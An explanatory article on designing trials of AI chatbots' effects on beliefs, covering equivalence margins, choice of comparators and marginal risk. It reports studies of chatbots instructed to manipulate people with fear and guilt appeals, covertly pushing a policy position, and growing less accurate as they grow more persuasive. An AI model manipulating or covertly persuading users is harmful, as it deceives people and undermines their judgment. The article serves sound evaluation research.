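# Comparison conditions and equivalence margins in trials of AI's effects on beliefs

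## How a trial can show that two things have about the same effect

In trials of AI's effects on beliefs, researchers ask some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else, then measure what each group knows or believes. The alternative to the chatbot, called the comparator, is often internet search, as it was in one UK trial. The reassuring result in such a trial is that the chatbot was "no worse than" the comparator.

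It is hard to show by experiment that two things have about the same effect. The usual statistical tests are designed to detect a difference, and a failure to find one can mean either that there is none or that the experiment was too weak to detect it. Medical researchers met this problem when they began to test new drugs against existing drugs instead of placebos, and most of the methods and vocabulary for handling it come from their work.

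### Randomised comparisons and confidence intervals

To measure how using a chatbot instead of a search engine affects one person's beliefs, a researcher would need to know how those beliefs turned out with the chatbot and how they would have turned out with search. Only one of these outcomes can be observed. The other is the counterfactual, which a randomised trial estimates for a group rather than for a person. Researchers randomly assign people from one pool to use either the chatbot or search. The two groups then have no systematic difference in prior knowledge, politics, patience or anything else, including traits nobody measured, so the search group's average score estimates what the chatbot users would have scored on average with search.

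American, European and Japanese drug regulators set out this reasoning in a joint guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH E10), which the US Food and Drug Administration published as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The guideline describes two counterfactuals that a control group can represent, namely what would have happened to patients without the new treatment and what would have happened if they had received another treatment known to work. A trial that compares a chatbot with search estimates only the second kind.

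Measuring the same people before and after a chatbot conversation estimates neither. People may do better on a quiz the second time just because they have seen the questions. E10 classes before-and-after studies as uncontrolled or, at best, as relying on a control from outside the study.

Even a good randomised trial would have given a different estimate with other participants. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the observed difference. If they repeated the trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. Loosely, the interval contains the values compatible with the data. When a 95% interval excludes zero, the difference is "statistically significant" at the conventional 5% level.

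### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Suppose 40 people want to learn about a new vaccine. Half are randomly assigned to use a chatbot and half to use a search engine, then all take a quiz scored from 0 to 100. The chatbot users average 62 and the search users 66, and the standard deviation in each group is 20 points. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/20), about 6.3 points, so the 95% interval around the observed difference of −4 runs from about −17 to +9. Zero is well inside this interval (p is about 0.5), and a careless researcher would report that the chatbot did as well as search.

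But the same interval also contains a loss of 15 points, which would be a serious harm to public understanding of the vaccine. The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference. If the chatbot lowered users' scores by 5 points, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. The true gap would have to be about 18 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 4,000 people and the same averages, the interval would run from −5.2 to −2.8, which excludes zero, so the trial would have found a significant difference between the two conditions.

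Someone who wants to report "no significant difference" can improve the odds by recruiting fewer people, but Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* that a smaller sample does not make the groups more alike. They reviewed 16 studies that claimed that a remote or online health service was no worse than the traditional one. In seven, the researchers had only tested for a difference, failed to find one and declared the service non-inferior. Four of the 16 set no margin for what would count as worse.

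By then, ICH E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, had warned against this error. The guideline, a companion to E10 that the FDA also publishes, calls it "inappropriate" to conclude equivalence or non-inferiority from a non-significant test.

### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that two things have about the same effect, researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, called the margin (δ). They then test whether the data rule out any larger difference.

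Let d be the result in the AI condition minus the result in the comparator, on an outcome where higher is better. A negative d therefore means that the AI condition did worse. If the outcome is something bad, such as belief in a false claim, researchers reverse the scale first. With a 95% interval for d, the three possible claims are:

- **Superiority:** the whole interval lies above 0.
- **Non-inferiority:** the lower limit of the interval lies above −δ. The AI condition is worse by less than δ, if it is worse at all.
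- **Equivalence:** the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. The two conditions differ by less than δ in either direction.

Non-inferiority leaves the upper end free, since nobody minds if the AI condition turns out much better. Suppose researchers on the vaccine quiz had fixed δ at 5 points. These are some intervals they might get:

| 95% interval for d | Conclusion with δ = 5 |
| --- | --- |
| +1 to +6 | Superior, and therefore also non-inferior |
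| −3 to +7 | Non-inferior; equivalence not shown |
| −3 to +2 | Non-inferior and equivalent |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior and equivalent, yet worse than the comparator |
| −17 to +9 | Nothing shown in either direction |
| −9 to −6 | Worse by more than the margin |

The fourth row is correct. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives a medical example with a margin of 3 and an interval from −2.7 to −1.5. The new drug is non-inferior to the old one because the whole interval is above −3, and also inferior to it because the whole interval is below zero. In such a case "no worse than" is false, and the accurate phrase is "worse, but by less than we had agreed to care about". Whether that is good news depends entirely on δ. The 40-person trial in the fifth row fails to show non-inferiority, but this does not mean it has shown inferiority.

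Because the conclusion depends heavily on δ, researchers have to fix it before they see the data. Kummervold and colleagues warn that an investigator who picks the margin afterwards can reach almost any conclusion.

The margin also determines how many people a trial needs. For a quiz score with standard deviation σ, a 95% interval and a 90% chance of success, the number in each group is roughly

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (δ + d)²

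where d is now the true difference. With σ = 20, δ = 5 and no true difference at all, that comes to about 340 people per group, against the 20 in the invented trial. If the chatbot is truly 2 points worse, which is still inside the margin, the number rises to about 930. E9 contains a warning on exactly this point: researchers who plan on a true difference of zero will recruit too few people if the new treatment is slightly worse. Halving the margin, with no true difference, quadruples the numbers, so there is always some pressure to make δ generous.

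Sources differ in the order of subtraction and the width of the interval. The FDA subtracts in the opposite order, old drug minus new, and checks that the upper limit of the interval lies below the margin. This is the same test, but a positive difference means the new drug did worse. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) asks for 95% intervals for both non-inferiority and equivalence claims, while Schumi and Wittes report that equivalence trials typically use 90%. A 95% interval leaves at most a 2.5% chance of declaring non-inferiority when the true loss is as large as the margin, compared with 5% for a 90% interval.

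### Why medicine compares new drugs with old ones

The cleanest way to test a drug is to compare it with a placebo, an inert treatment that looks the same. But once doctors have a drug that prevents death or permanent injury, researchers can't ethically give some patients a placebo to test the next one. E10 calls a placebo "generally inappropriate" then, with occasional exceptions, such as when the standard treatment is so toxic that many patients refuse it. If going untreated would cause only temporary discomfort, the regulators generally accept a placebo, provided that patients know their options and nobody pressures them.

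So researchers turned to active comparators, which themselves affect the outcome. They did not always need the new drug to beat the old one. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a tuberculosis drug with a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects, which might be worth having even if it worked slightly less well than the old one.

Regulators still wanted to know whether the new drug worked at all, though, and without a placebo group they had to get there in two steps. Write N, C and P for the average outcomes under the new drug, the comparator and placebo. Then

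N − P = (N − C) + (C − P)

The new trial measures only N − C. The other term, the old drug's advantage over placebo, has to come from earlier trials, and the argument fails if the old drug had no such advantage in the new trial. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) quotes a regulation, unchanged since 1985, which says that similar results can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". A trial that compares only the two drugs cannot distinguish between these cases.

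The FDA also uses "non-inferior" in a narrower sense than most readers would guess. Its methods aim to show that a new drug has some effect, not that it works as well as the old one. Anyone who uses the word in a chatbot trial needs to say which claim they mean.

Three ideas describe what can go wrong once the placebo group has gone.

*Assay sensitivity* is a trial's ability to detect a difference of the relevant size if one exists. Without it, a trial comparing a good drug with placebo will usually be wasted because it fails to show that the drug is better, while a non-inferiority trial can wrongly suggest that a useless drug is non-inferior. Schumi and Wittes describe a hypothetical trial in which botched randomisation gives each group an equal mix of the two drugs. The groups would have similar results whatever the drugs do, so the trial would appear to show non-inferiority.

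The *constancy assumption* is that the comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier trials that established its effect. Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, illustrates it with vancomycin, an antibiotic to which some bacteria have become resistant. Among patients with resistant infections, a new antibiotic could match vancomycin because neither works. Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, cautions that even without resistance, a drug's advantage over placebo may be smaller now than when it was last measured.

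*Biocreep* is the gradual loss of benefit when researchers compare each new product only with the last one accepted. For example, drug B is a little worse than drug A, and drug C is a little worse than B, but both differences are within the margin. After enough rounds, the newest drug may be no better than placebo, even though every trial succeeded.

### The regulatory texts

E9, which covers statistics, dates from 1998, and the ICH endorsed E10, which covers control groups, in 2000. E9 has since gained an addendum on estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate: the effect of what, on whom, and compared with what. The FDA's 2016 guidance goes into much more detail on margins, and the FDA still listed it as final in March 2026.

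The EMA is revising its guidance. Its October 2025 draft will replace a 2005 document on choosing the margin and a 2000 document on switching between superiority and non-inferiority. Public consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and in August the EMA still described the text as a draft. The draft shows where European practice is heading, but its details could change.

For chatbot trials, the most useful difference between the two agencies is the scope of their guidance. The FDA states that its guidance makes no recommendations about evaluating a drug's safety. The EMA treats "non-inferior safety" as an objective in its own right, which means showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. A claim that a chatbot misleads people no more than search does is more like a claim of non-inferior safety than a claim that a drug works.

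### The same problem in research on beliefs

Belief researchers usually use an active comparator for a different reason. No rule forbids them to withhold a chatbot, but people who want to know whether a vaccine is safe and don't ask a chatbot usually consult something else, such as a search engine, a leaflet, a relative or a doctor. If the question is what chatbots change in practice, the realistic comparison is with these other sources, which also change beliefs.

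The ambiguity in the 1985 regulation then applies again. If chatbot users and search users finish with the same score on the vaccine quiz, both groups may have learned a great deal, or neither may have learned anything. If the search results were full of false claims that week, both groups may have ended up worse informed than when they started, and the chatbot would still count as non-inferior.

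Belief researchers can often use a placebo group where cancer researchers can't. They can add a third group that chats with an AI about an unrelated topic, and so measure how much the chatbot and search each changed beliefs. For most topics, this does no serious harm. In a vaccine study, for example, participants could talk to an AI about gardening for ten minutes and read accurate information about the vaccine afterwards. The ethical objection to placebo groups in medicine applies here only where a delay or a mistaken belief could hurt someone, such as when participants have symptoms that need prompt treatment.

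## Deciding what the trial has to show

### The decision and the harm feared

Three organisations might commission the vaccine trial for different reasons. A developer wants to know whether to release a new model. A health ministry is considering a warning against asking chatbots about vaccines. A regulator is drafting a rule that would make chatbots link to official advice whenever someone asks about vaccine safety.

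The developer needs to know whether the new model leaves people worse informed than whatever they use now. The ministry needs to know what people would consult if they heeded the warning, and whether they would learn more from that source. The useful comparison for the regulator is between a chatbot with the links and the same chatbot without them, so search hardly matters.

The decision also determines which mistake is worse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that in trials of whether AI makes people better at causing harm, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. In a non-inferiority trial, however, higher power reduces the chance that a harmless chatbot fails, while the confidence level limits the chance of false reassurance. An organisation that particularly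 fears false reassurance could ask for a 99% interval instead of a 95% one, which cuts the maximum chance of it from 2.5% to 0.5%.

Planners also have to name the harm precisely, because it is easy to test for one harm and then reassure people about another. In the UK trial, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) were worried that biased or invented answers would misinform voters. They had 1,147 people research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and measured agreement with true and false statements before and after. They concluded that the move to chatbots may not increase belief in political misinformation, which is close to what they measured. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Its public summary, *Do chatbots inform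 or misinform voters?*, goes further and suggests that concerns about chatbots' impact on politics and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". A test of factual beliefs can't show that, because some of those concerns are about persuasion and political slant.

### Accuracy and attitudes

Accuracy of belief is the easiest outcome to defend because it is clear which direction of change is harmful. If more people believe a false claim about a vaccine, that is bad whatever their politics, so a one-sided test of non-inferiority suits this outcome. Luettgau and colleagues used 16 statements, eight true and eight false, and took the true ones from reports by think tanks of varying political leanings. Any such list is limited because a chatbot can mislead people about something that isn't on it.

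Attitude scales have no worse end, so a non-inferiority test makes no sense for them. Whether immigration should fall, for example, is not a factual question, so neither more nor less support for reducing it is a harm in itself. But many people would object if a chatbot moved its users towards a view without telling them that it favours one. Pushes to the left and to the right count equally, so researchers need an equivalence test with a limit on each side.

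A chatbot can easily pass on accuracy and fail on attitudes. Suppose it answers questions about a carbon tax truthfully but draws only on sources that oppose the tax. Users learn that the tax raises fuel bills but never hear about the rebate that most households would get. On a factual quiz with δ = 5, the 95% interval for chatbot minus search runs from −3 to +1, so the chatbot is non-inferior. On a 0–100 scale of support for the tax, the researchers had agreed to ignore differences of up to 4 points either way, but the interval runs from −14 to −8. Support is about 11 points lower with the chatbot than with search, even though the chatbot said nothing false.

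The numbers are invented, but the design is realistic. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a fact-checking chatbot that its designers restricted to news sites of one political leaning and instructed to frame its replies to match.

A change of attitude isn't necessarily a harm, since someone who learns that crime has fallen may reasonably change their mind about sentencing. In the UK trial, researching a topic moved people towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones, by an estimated 0.23 on the statistical model's log-odds scale. The estimated difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, but its interval, −0.12 to 0.16, includes differences more than half as large as the shift itself. Both groups may have found good evidence that happened to favour progressive positions, or both may have read material with the same slant. Researchers can't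 tell which by comparing only these two groups, so they would need a further reference point, such as a briefing that people on both sides accept as balanced.

Chatbots can also become less accurate as they become more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, but where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. This finding doesn't show whether users' beliefs became less accurate too. When Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user, they found no detectable change in users' belief in true and false statements compared with the ordinary version.

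That null result is weaker evidence than it looks. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so the average over all participants could show no movement even if the chatbot had persuaded every one of them. To detect this persuasion, researchers have to score movement towards the side the chatbot took. The statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues describe has no term for that side.

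### Strength of belief, confidence, trust and polarisation

Some influence leaves people on the same side but more or less sure of it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the US to rate claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. They blocked the 50% mark so that everyone had to take a side, and they measured belief switch (changing sides) separately from belief shift (moving towards or away from the AI's position). Highly confident responses shifted beliefs but were less effective at making people change sides, so a trial that counted only changes of side would have underestimated their influence.

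Confidence in one's knowledge is harmful only when the knowledge is wrong, so it is more useful for a safety trial to count the people who are both confident and wrong than to measure knowledge and confidence separately. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help, with US crime rates and vaccine safety as the topics. The ChatGPT users learned more than the unaided group and were confident in what they had learned, but did not differ substantively from the Google users in knowledge or confidence. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of how people learn about politics from chatbots, also treats knowledge and confidence as separate outcomes.

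Trust raises a similar problem, since more trust in newspapers is an improvement only if the newspapers deserve it. A trial can show that a chatbot changed trust no more than search did, but calling a change in either direction harmful requires a separate argument about which institutions are trustworthy.

Polarisation is a change in how attitudes are spread across a group, so the group's average can hide it completely. Suppose half the participants start at 40 on an attitude scale and half at 60, and a flattering chatbot agrees with everyone. If the two halves finish at 30 and 70, the average is still 50. A test on the average would show perfect equivalence, even though the gap between the two halves has doubled. Researchers concerned about polarisation have to test that gap, or each person's distance from the midpoint.

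The UK trial measured "extremism change" by counting people whose rating crossed 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is closer to a measure of changing sides than of extremism, because it counts someone who moves from 3 to 4, the midpoint, but not someone who moves from 5 to 7.

If the decision depends on two harms, the chatbot should have to pass a test for each. This needs no statistical correction for testing twice, because requiring a second pass only makes it harder to pass by luck, but it reduces the trial's power. A harmless chatbot with a 90% chance of passing each test has about an 81% chance of passing both if the results are independent.

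### The effect of a chatbot and the effect of a conversation

"The effect of talking to a chatbot" can mean several things, and a randomised trial can measure only some of them. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain why with a hypothetical study of political rudeness. Researchers randomly assign people to a polite or a rude chatbot and then ask how they feel about democratic institutions. In the rude condition, a 40-year-old therapist calms the exchange down, while a 22-year-old internet troll opens with an insult and gets a worse one back. Only the troll has a rude conversation, partly because of his personality, which may also affect how he feels about democratic institutions.

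The study can estimate the *assignment effect*, which Fresh and Shin write as

τ_Z = E[Y(z) − Y(z′)]

Here Y(z) is the outcome a person would have if the researchers assigned them to condition z, Y(z′) is the same person's outcome under the other condition, and E is the average over people. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates τ_Z. The *conversation effect* has the same form, E[Y(c) − Y(c′)], but c and c′ are complete conversations. The researchers did not assign these at random, because each participant helped to write their own.

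Suppose researchers read the transcripts from a full-sized vaccine trial and find that 30 of the 340 chatbot users received a false claim, and that these 30 scored 10 points lower than the rest. The false claims may not have caused the difference. People who already distrusted the vaccine may have asked leading questions that drew out worse answers, and they might have scored low anyway. Random assignment balanced the chatbot users against the search users, but it did not balance these 30 against the other 310.

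For a release decision, the assignment effect is usually the right quantity to estimate. Fresh and Shin use the word *policy* for everything that governs how a chatbot replies, including its instructions and settings, and define the policy effect as the effect of deploying one system rather than another. Randomly assigning people to systems identifies this effect if each system stays the same throughout the trial, which rules out mid-trial updates and chatbots that learn from earlier participants. The estimate combines the effects of tone, length, accuracy and everything else that differs between the systems. That may not matter to a developer choosing between two models, but a regulator who wants to ban one practice needs to know the effect of that practice alone.

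The regulator can move the randomisation closer to the practice. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising at a chosen turn of the conversation. For instance, whenever a user asks about side effects, the software could randomly include or omit a link to official advice in its next reply. This would measure the link's effect at those points in those conversations, and the result may not hold elsewhere.

The assignment effect also depends on how often harmful conversations happen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly promoted a position on universal basic income during ordinary use. It concludes that chatbots can be highly persuasive once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations are rare in everyday use. If one such conversation moves attitudes by 10 points and 3% of users have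 one, the average effect of having the chatbot is 0.3 points. A laboratory trial that puts every participant through the conversation will report 10 points. The 0.3-point effect is relevant to whether to release the chatbot, while the 10-point effect is relevant to whether to forbid covert persuasion, because the 3% have grounds for complaint even if the average effect is small.

Fresh and Shin advise choosing the quantity before designing the study. For the developer's vaccine trial, it might be the average difference in quiz score between adults assigned to spend ten minutes with this version of the chatbot and adults assigned to spend ten minutes with a search engine, measured one week later. The trial would cover adults who want to know whether the vaccine is safe, and the analysis would count everyone assigned to either condition, including those who gave up. Most of the disagreements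 that could arise after the results come in are easier to discuss beforehand, using a specific description like this one.

### No worse than what exists, or below a fixed limit

"No worse than search" is a relative standard. An absolute standard sets a limit that does not depend on what else people use, such as "the chatbot must not lower quiz scores by more than 3 points compared with an unrelated conversation".

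Transport engineers have long used relative standards. In European rail, they can show that a new system is safe enough by applying the French principle GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". "Globally" means "taken as a whole", so an engineer may offset a weakness in one part with a strength in another. French law has a version called GAME, in which *équivalent* replaces *aussi bon*. It requires any new metro or tram system to be at least as safe overall as existing or comparable ones, taking account of advances in good engineering practice.

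The French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport explains how to apply the rule in STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), and several of its conditions would also improve a chatbot trial:

- The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. Matching an unsafe system is not enough.
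- The new system gets no credit for drawing people away from more dangerous transport, such as roads. STRMTG expects that such credit would drag standards down. The equivalent for a chatbot would be credit for every user it lured from a conspiracy forum.
- Fewer small accidents cannot make up for a higher risk of a collision or derailment. By the same logic, correcting many minor misconceptions would not excuse a chatbot that sometimes gave voters the wrong election date.

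A relative standard can also be stricter than "no worse". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a "positive risk balance" as a requirement that automated vehicles carry less risk than human drivers. A trial using that standard would have to show superiority.

In AI policy, the relative approach is usually called marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline. In the earlier drug-trial notation, N is now the chatbot, C is search and P is a placebo conversation, so the marginal effect is N − C and the total effect is N − P.

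Supporters of using marginal risk point out that it can be measured. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that when developers report on attempts to elicit dangerous output, they rarely include what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search, so readers can't tell what the AI added. They propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it. This ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the baseline. It equals 2 when a bad outcome goes from 1% to 2% of people, and also when it goes from 30% to 60%. A belief trial should therefore also report the difference between the two percentages.

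Measurability is a weaker argument for focusing on marginal risk in belief research than in weapons research, because a belief trial can usually include a placebo group, such as one that chats about gardening, and measure the total effect as well. A defender of marginal risk can answer that a chat about gardening is a strange benchmark for policy.

Measuring marginal risk also avoids blaming AI for harms that would exist anyway. An absolute standard may be impossible to meet, even for what people already use. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds requirements in German law on automated driving that, taken literally, would prohibit it altogether, because some risk always remains. Other wording in the law softens these requirements by implying a comparison with human drivers.

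The baseline may itself be unacceptable, as when search results are full of false claims. If searching lowers vaccine quiz scores by 6 points compared with a placebo conversation and the chatbot lowers them by 7, the chatbot is only 1 point worse than searching. It would therefore pass a large enough trial with δ = 5, despite lowering scores.

The best reply is that withdrawing the chatbot would send its users back to search, where they would still lose 6 points, so the remedy is to fix the search results. This reply is good as long as each chatbot conversation replaces a search. When people ask a chatbot things they would never have looked up, each conversation adds the full 7 points of harm.

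The other main objection is that small additions accumulate, as small losses do in biocreep. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls the AI version "risk creep". The Forum is concerned with extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, but the same arithmetic applies to effects on beliefs. If someone uses five AI products side by side that each lower their accuracy by 1 point, and the losses add up, their accuracy falls by 5 points.

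One answer is to fix the baseline at a particular date, so that developers can't use earlier products to excuse later ones. The Forum, whose members would be bound by such a rule, objects that it could hold back careful developers while careless ones carry on, and that it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. Some developers' policies therefore let them take competitors' models into account. A fixed date is also impractical for belief trials, because nobody can give participants the internet as it was in 2023. An absolute ceiling avoids both difficulties, but someone has to choose the number. Rail engineers can count deaths and injuries, but there is no accepted figure for how much false belief a society should tolerate.

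According to Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, European rail rules supplement comparison with upper limits on failure rates where a purely technical fault could have critical or catastrophic consequences. For new kinds of automated road transport with no comparable predecessor, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) cites a provision in French law for a dedicated safety study instead of a comparison. A chatbot that remembers a user for months and talks to them every evening may also lack a comparable predecessor, since search offers nothing similar.

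A belief trial can combine the two standards in the same way. The chatbot would have to be non-inferior to search on average accuracy. For a few dangerous false beliefs, such as that a vaccine replaces emergency treatment, the share of users who hold the belief afterward would also have to stay below a fixed limit. A low limit requires a large sample, because even if nobody in the chatbot group picked up the belief, the group would need about 370 people to bring the upper end of a 95% interval down to 1%.

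## Choosing the comparison condition

### One chatbot, three verdicts

Suppose the vaccine trial has four groups of 1,000 people. The first group uses the chatbot for ten minutes and averages 62 on the quiz. The second has a placebo conversation about gardening and averages 55. People in the third group do whatever they would normally do to find out about a vaccine, which for some of them is nothing, and average 61. The fourth group reads a good official leaflet and averages 70. With a standard deviation of 20 and δ = 5, the results are:

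| Comparator | Chatbot minus comparator (95% interval) | How the chatbot looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo conversation | +7 (+5.2 to +8.8) | Beneficial: superior |
| Usual behaviour | +1 (−0.8 to +2.8) | Neutral: equivalent |
| Official leaflet | −8 (−9.8 to −6.2) | Harmful: worse by more than the margin |

Every row describes the same 1,000 chatbot users with the same scores. The chatbot's developer could truthfully publish the first row, and a critic could truthfully publish the third. "Harmful" in the third row means that people would know less if they used the chatbot instead of the leaflet, though they would still know more than if they had talked about gardening.

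A weak comparator makes a chatbot's effect on beliefs look larger than a strong one would. This favours the AI when the trial tests whether it teaches people, but makes it look more dangerous when the trial tests whether it manipulates them.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, found a milder version of this pattern. They recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, as far as the parents knew. One group saw no message, one read government health material, and the other two groups talked to different versions of GPT-4o that encouraged vaccination. Compared with no message, the standard chatbot raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations, but the government material raised it by 0.53. After 45 days, only the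 government material still had a detectable effect.

### No contact and waiting lists

People in a no-contact group answer the questions twice and do nothing in between. Their scores show how answers would have changed without the chatbot, through news events or practice at the quiz. But the chatbot users have also spent ten minutes thinking about vaccines and may have guessed what the researchers hope to find, and this comparison can't separate those influences from the effect of what the chatbot wrote. No contact is still the right comparator when the realistic alternative to the chatbot is nothing, as it is for people who would never have looked the question up.

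Receiving no message also takes less effort than talking to a chatbot, so fewer people drop out. In the HPV trial, 90% of the no-message group answered the main question afterwards, compared with about 81% of each chatbot group. The parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines. If hesitant parents drop out mainly from the chatbot groups, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it is. Sehgal and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping everyone in the analysis and estimating the missing answers statistically.

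Psychotherapy researchers often use a waiting list as the control group, promising its members the treatment later. This choice has a large effect on results. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy outperformed a waiting list by 0.95 standard deviations, but usual care by only 0.63. The gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between the two sets of trials.

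Most of the gap seems to come from the control groups. Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and patients in usual care by 0.64. Cuijpers and colleagues found few signs that patients in therapy did better in one kind of trial than in the other. Usual care may help, but waiting may also hinder improvement. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness*, an analysis of school programmes against anxiety and depression, found that in programmes for selected pupils, control pupils who received nothing had 0.37 standard deviations less anxiety than those on a waiting list. In programmes for all pupils, the type of control group made no detectable difference.

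One explanation is that people put off changing until their turn comes. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption*, the protocol for a trial of this effect, describes a smoking study in which some people who had to wait decided to put off quitting. A parent who expects to use a vaccine chatbot next month might likewise postpone reading about the vaccine. A ten-minute survey leaves little time for such delays, but in a trial lasting weeks, a waiting list could make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

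### A placebo conversation

With a placebo conversation, both groups type to an AI for the same length of time, so any difference between them should come from what the conversation was about. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic as the placebo. Researchers need a comparator like this to measure a chatbot's total effect.

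The topic has to be inert, though, and researchers can't be sure that any particular topic is. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use placebos inconsistently and with little evidence to guide them, and recommended averaging over many placebos instead of relying on one. To show that this is practical, they generated 5,000 placebo texts with GPT-2, an early language model, and used them in two experiments with 2,975 people.

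In a chatbot trial, the software could draw each control participant's topic at random from a long list. Suppose that one topic in fifty, home remedies, lowers vaccine scores by 5 points and the others have no effect. Researchers who used only home remedies as the control topic would overestimate the chatbot's effect by 5 points. If they drew from all fifty topics, the error would be 0.1 points.

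Averaging across placebo topics can't remove an effect that every topic shares. If any pleasant chat with an AI makes people trust AI more, the placebo group will trust it more too, and comparing the two groups won't show the change. Researchers concerned about trust in AI should therefore add a no-contact group.

### Static text

Researchers compare a chatbot with a page of text when they want to know whether conversation adds anything to reading. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 and others talk to the model. The message moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. Some of this difference may be due to the number of arguments people saw, because the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for a model to make many more arguments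 than fit in 200 words.

Giving both groups the same content is better. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 894 people in the US and India received the same political information either from a chatbot or as a list. The chatbot group felt that they had learned more than the list group, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

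Jaidka and colleagues ran their own trial in the US, India and Singapore, testing corrections of false captions on real photographs. Compared with people who saw unrelated news, chatbot users improved at judging claims by 0.097 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect. Readers of a written explanation improved by 0.042, which was not significant. The difference between the two, about 0.055, is too small to be significant in a trial of that size, so the results do not show that the chatbot worked better than the explanation. A week later, neither group had a detectable advantage.

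Researchers control the quality of the text, and a dull or muddled page will make almost any chatbot look good. Requiring participants to read the page may make the chatbot look worse than it would outside the trial, because a page kept on screen for three minutes gets more attention than most leaflets do.

### Google DeepMind's slanted cards

Text can also be one-sided, as it was in the largest trials of AI manipulation that Google DeepMind has published. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements.

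About a third of them then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one option using manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. Another third talked to the same model with the same hidden goal, but its instructions prohibited deceiving them and did not mention manipulative tactics. The rest turned over information cards, which also favoured one option. In the finance studies, someone whose cards favoured the risky fund saw three arguments for it and three against the safe one. Afterwards everyone gave a final view and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or investing part of a bonus.

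Akbulut and colleagues counted people as changing sides if they started against the favoured option and crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted people who started neutral or in favour as having "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the published counts. The odds ratios compare each AI group with the cards. The odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who did not.

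| Domain and outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratios against cards (hidden goal; told to manipulate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance, changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05; 3.44 |
| Policy, changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83; 2.10 |
| Health, changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79; 1.42 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53; 4.76 |
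| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39; 1.46 |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73; 1.04 |

The effects on behaviour were smaller. When the model was instructed to manipulate, the odds of investing the bonus were 1.52 times as high as with the cards (95% interval 1.28 to 1.81), and the odds of signing a petition were 1.34 times as high (1.13 to 1.58). In the health studies, neither AI group differed detectably from the card group in behaviour.

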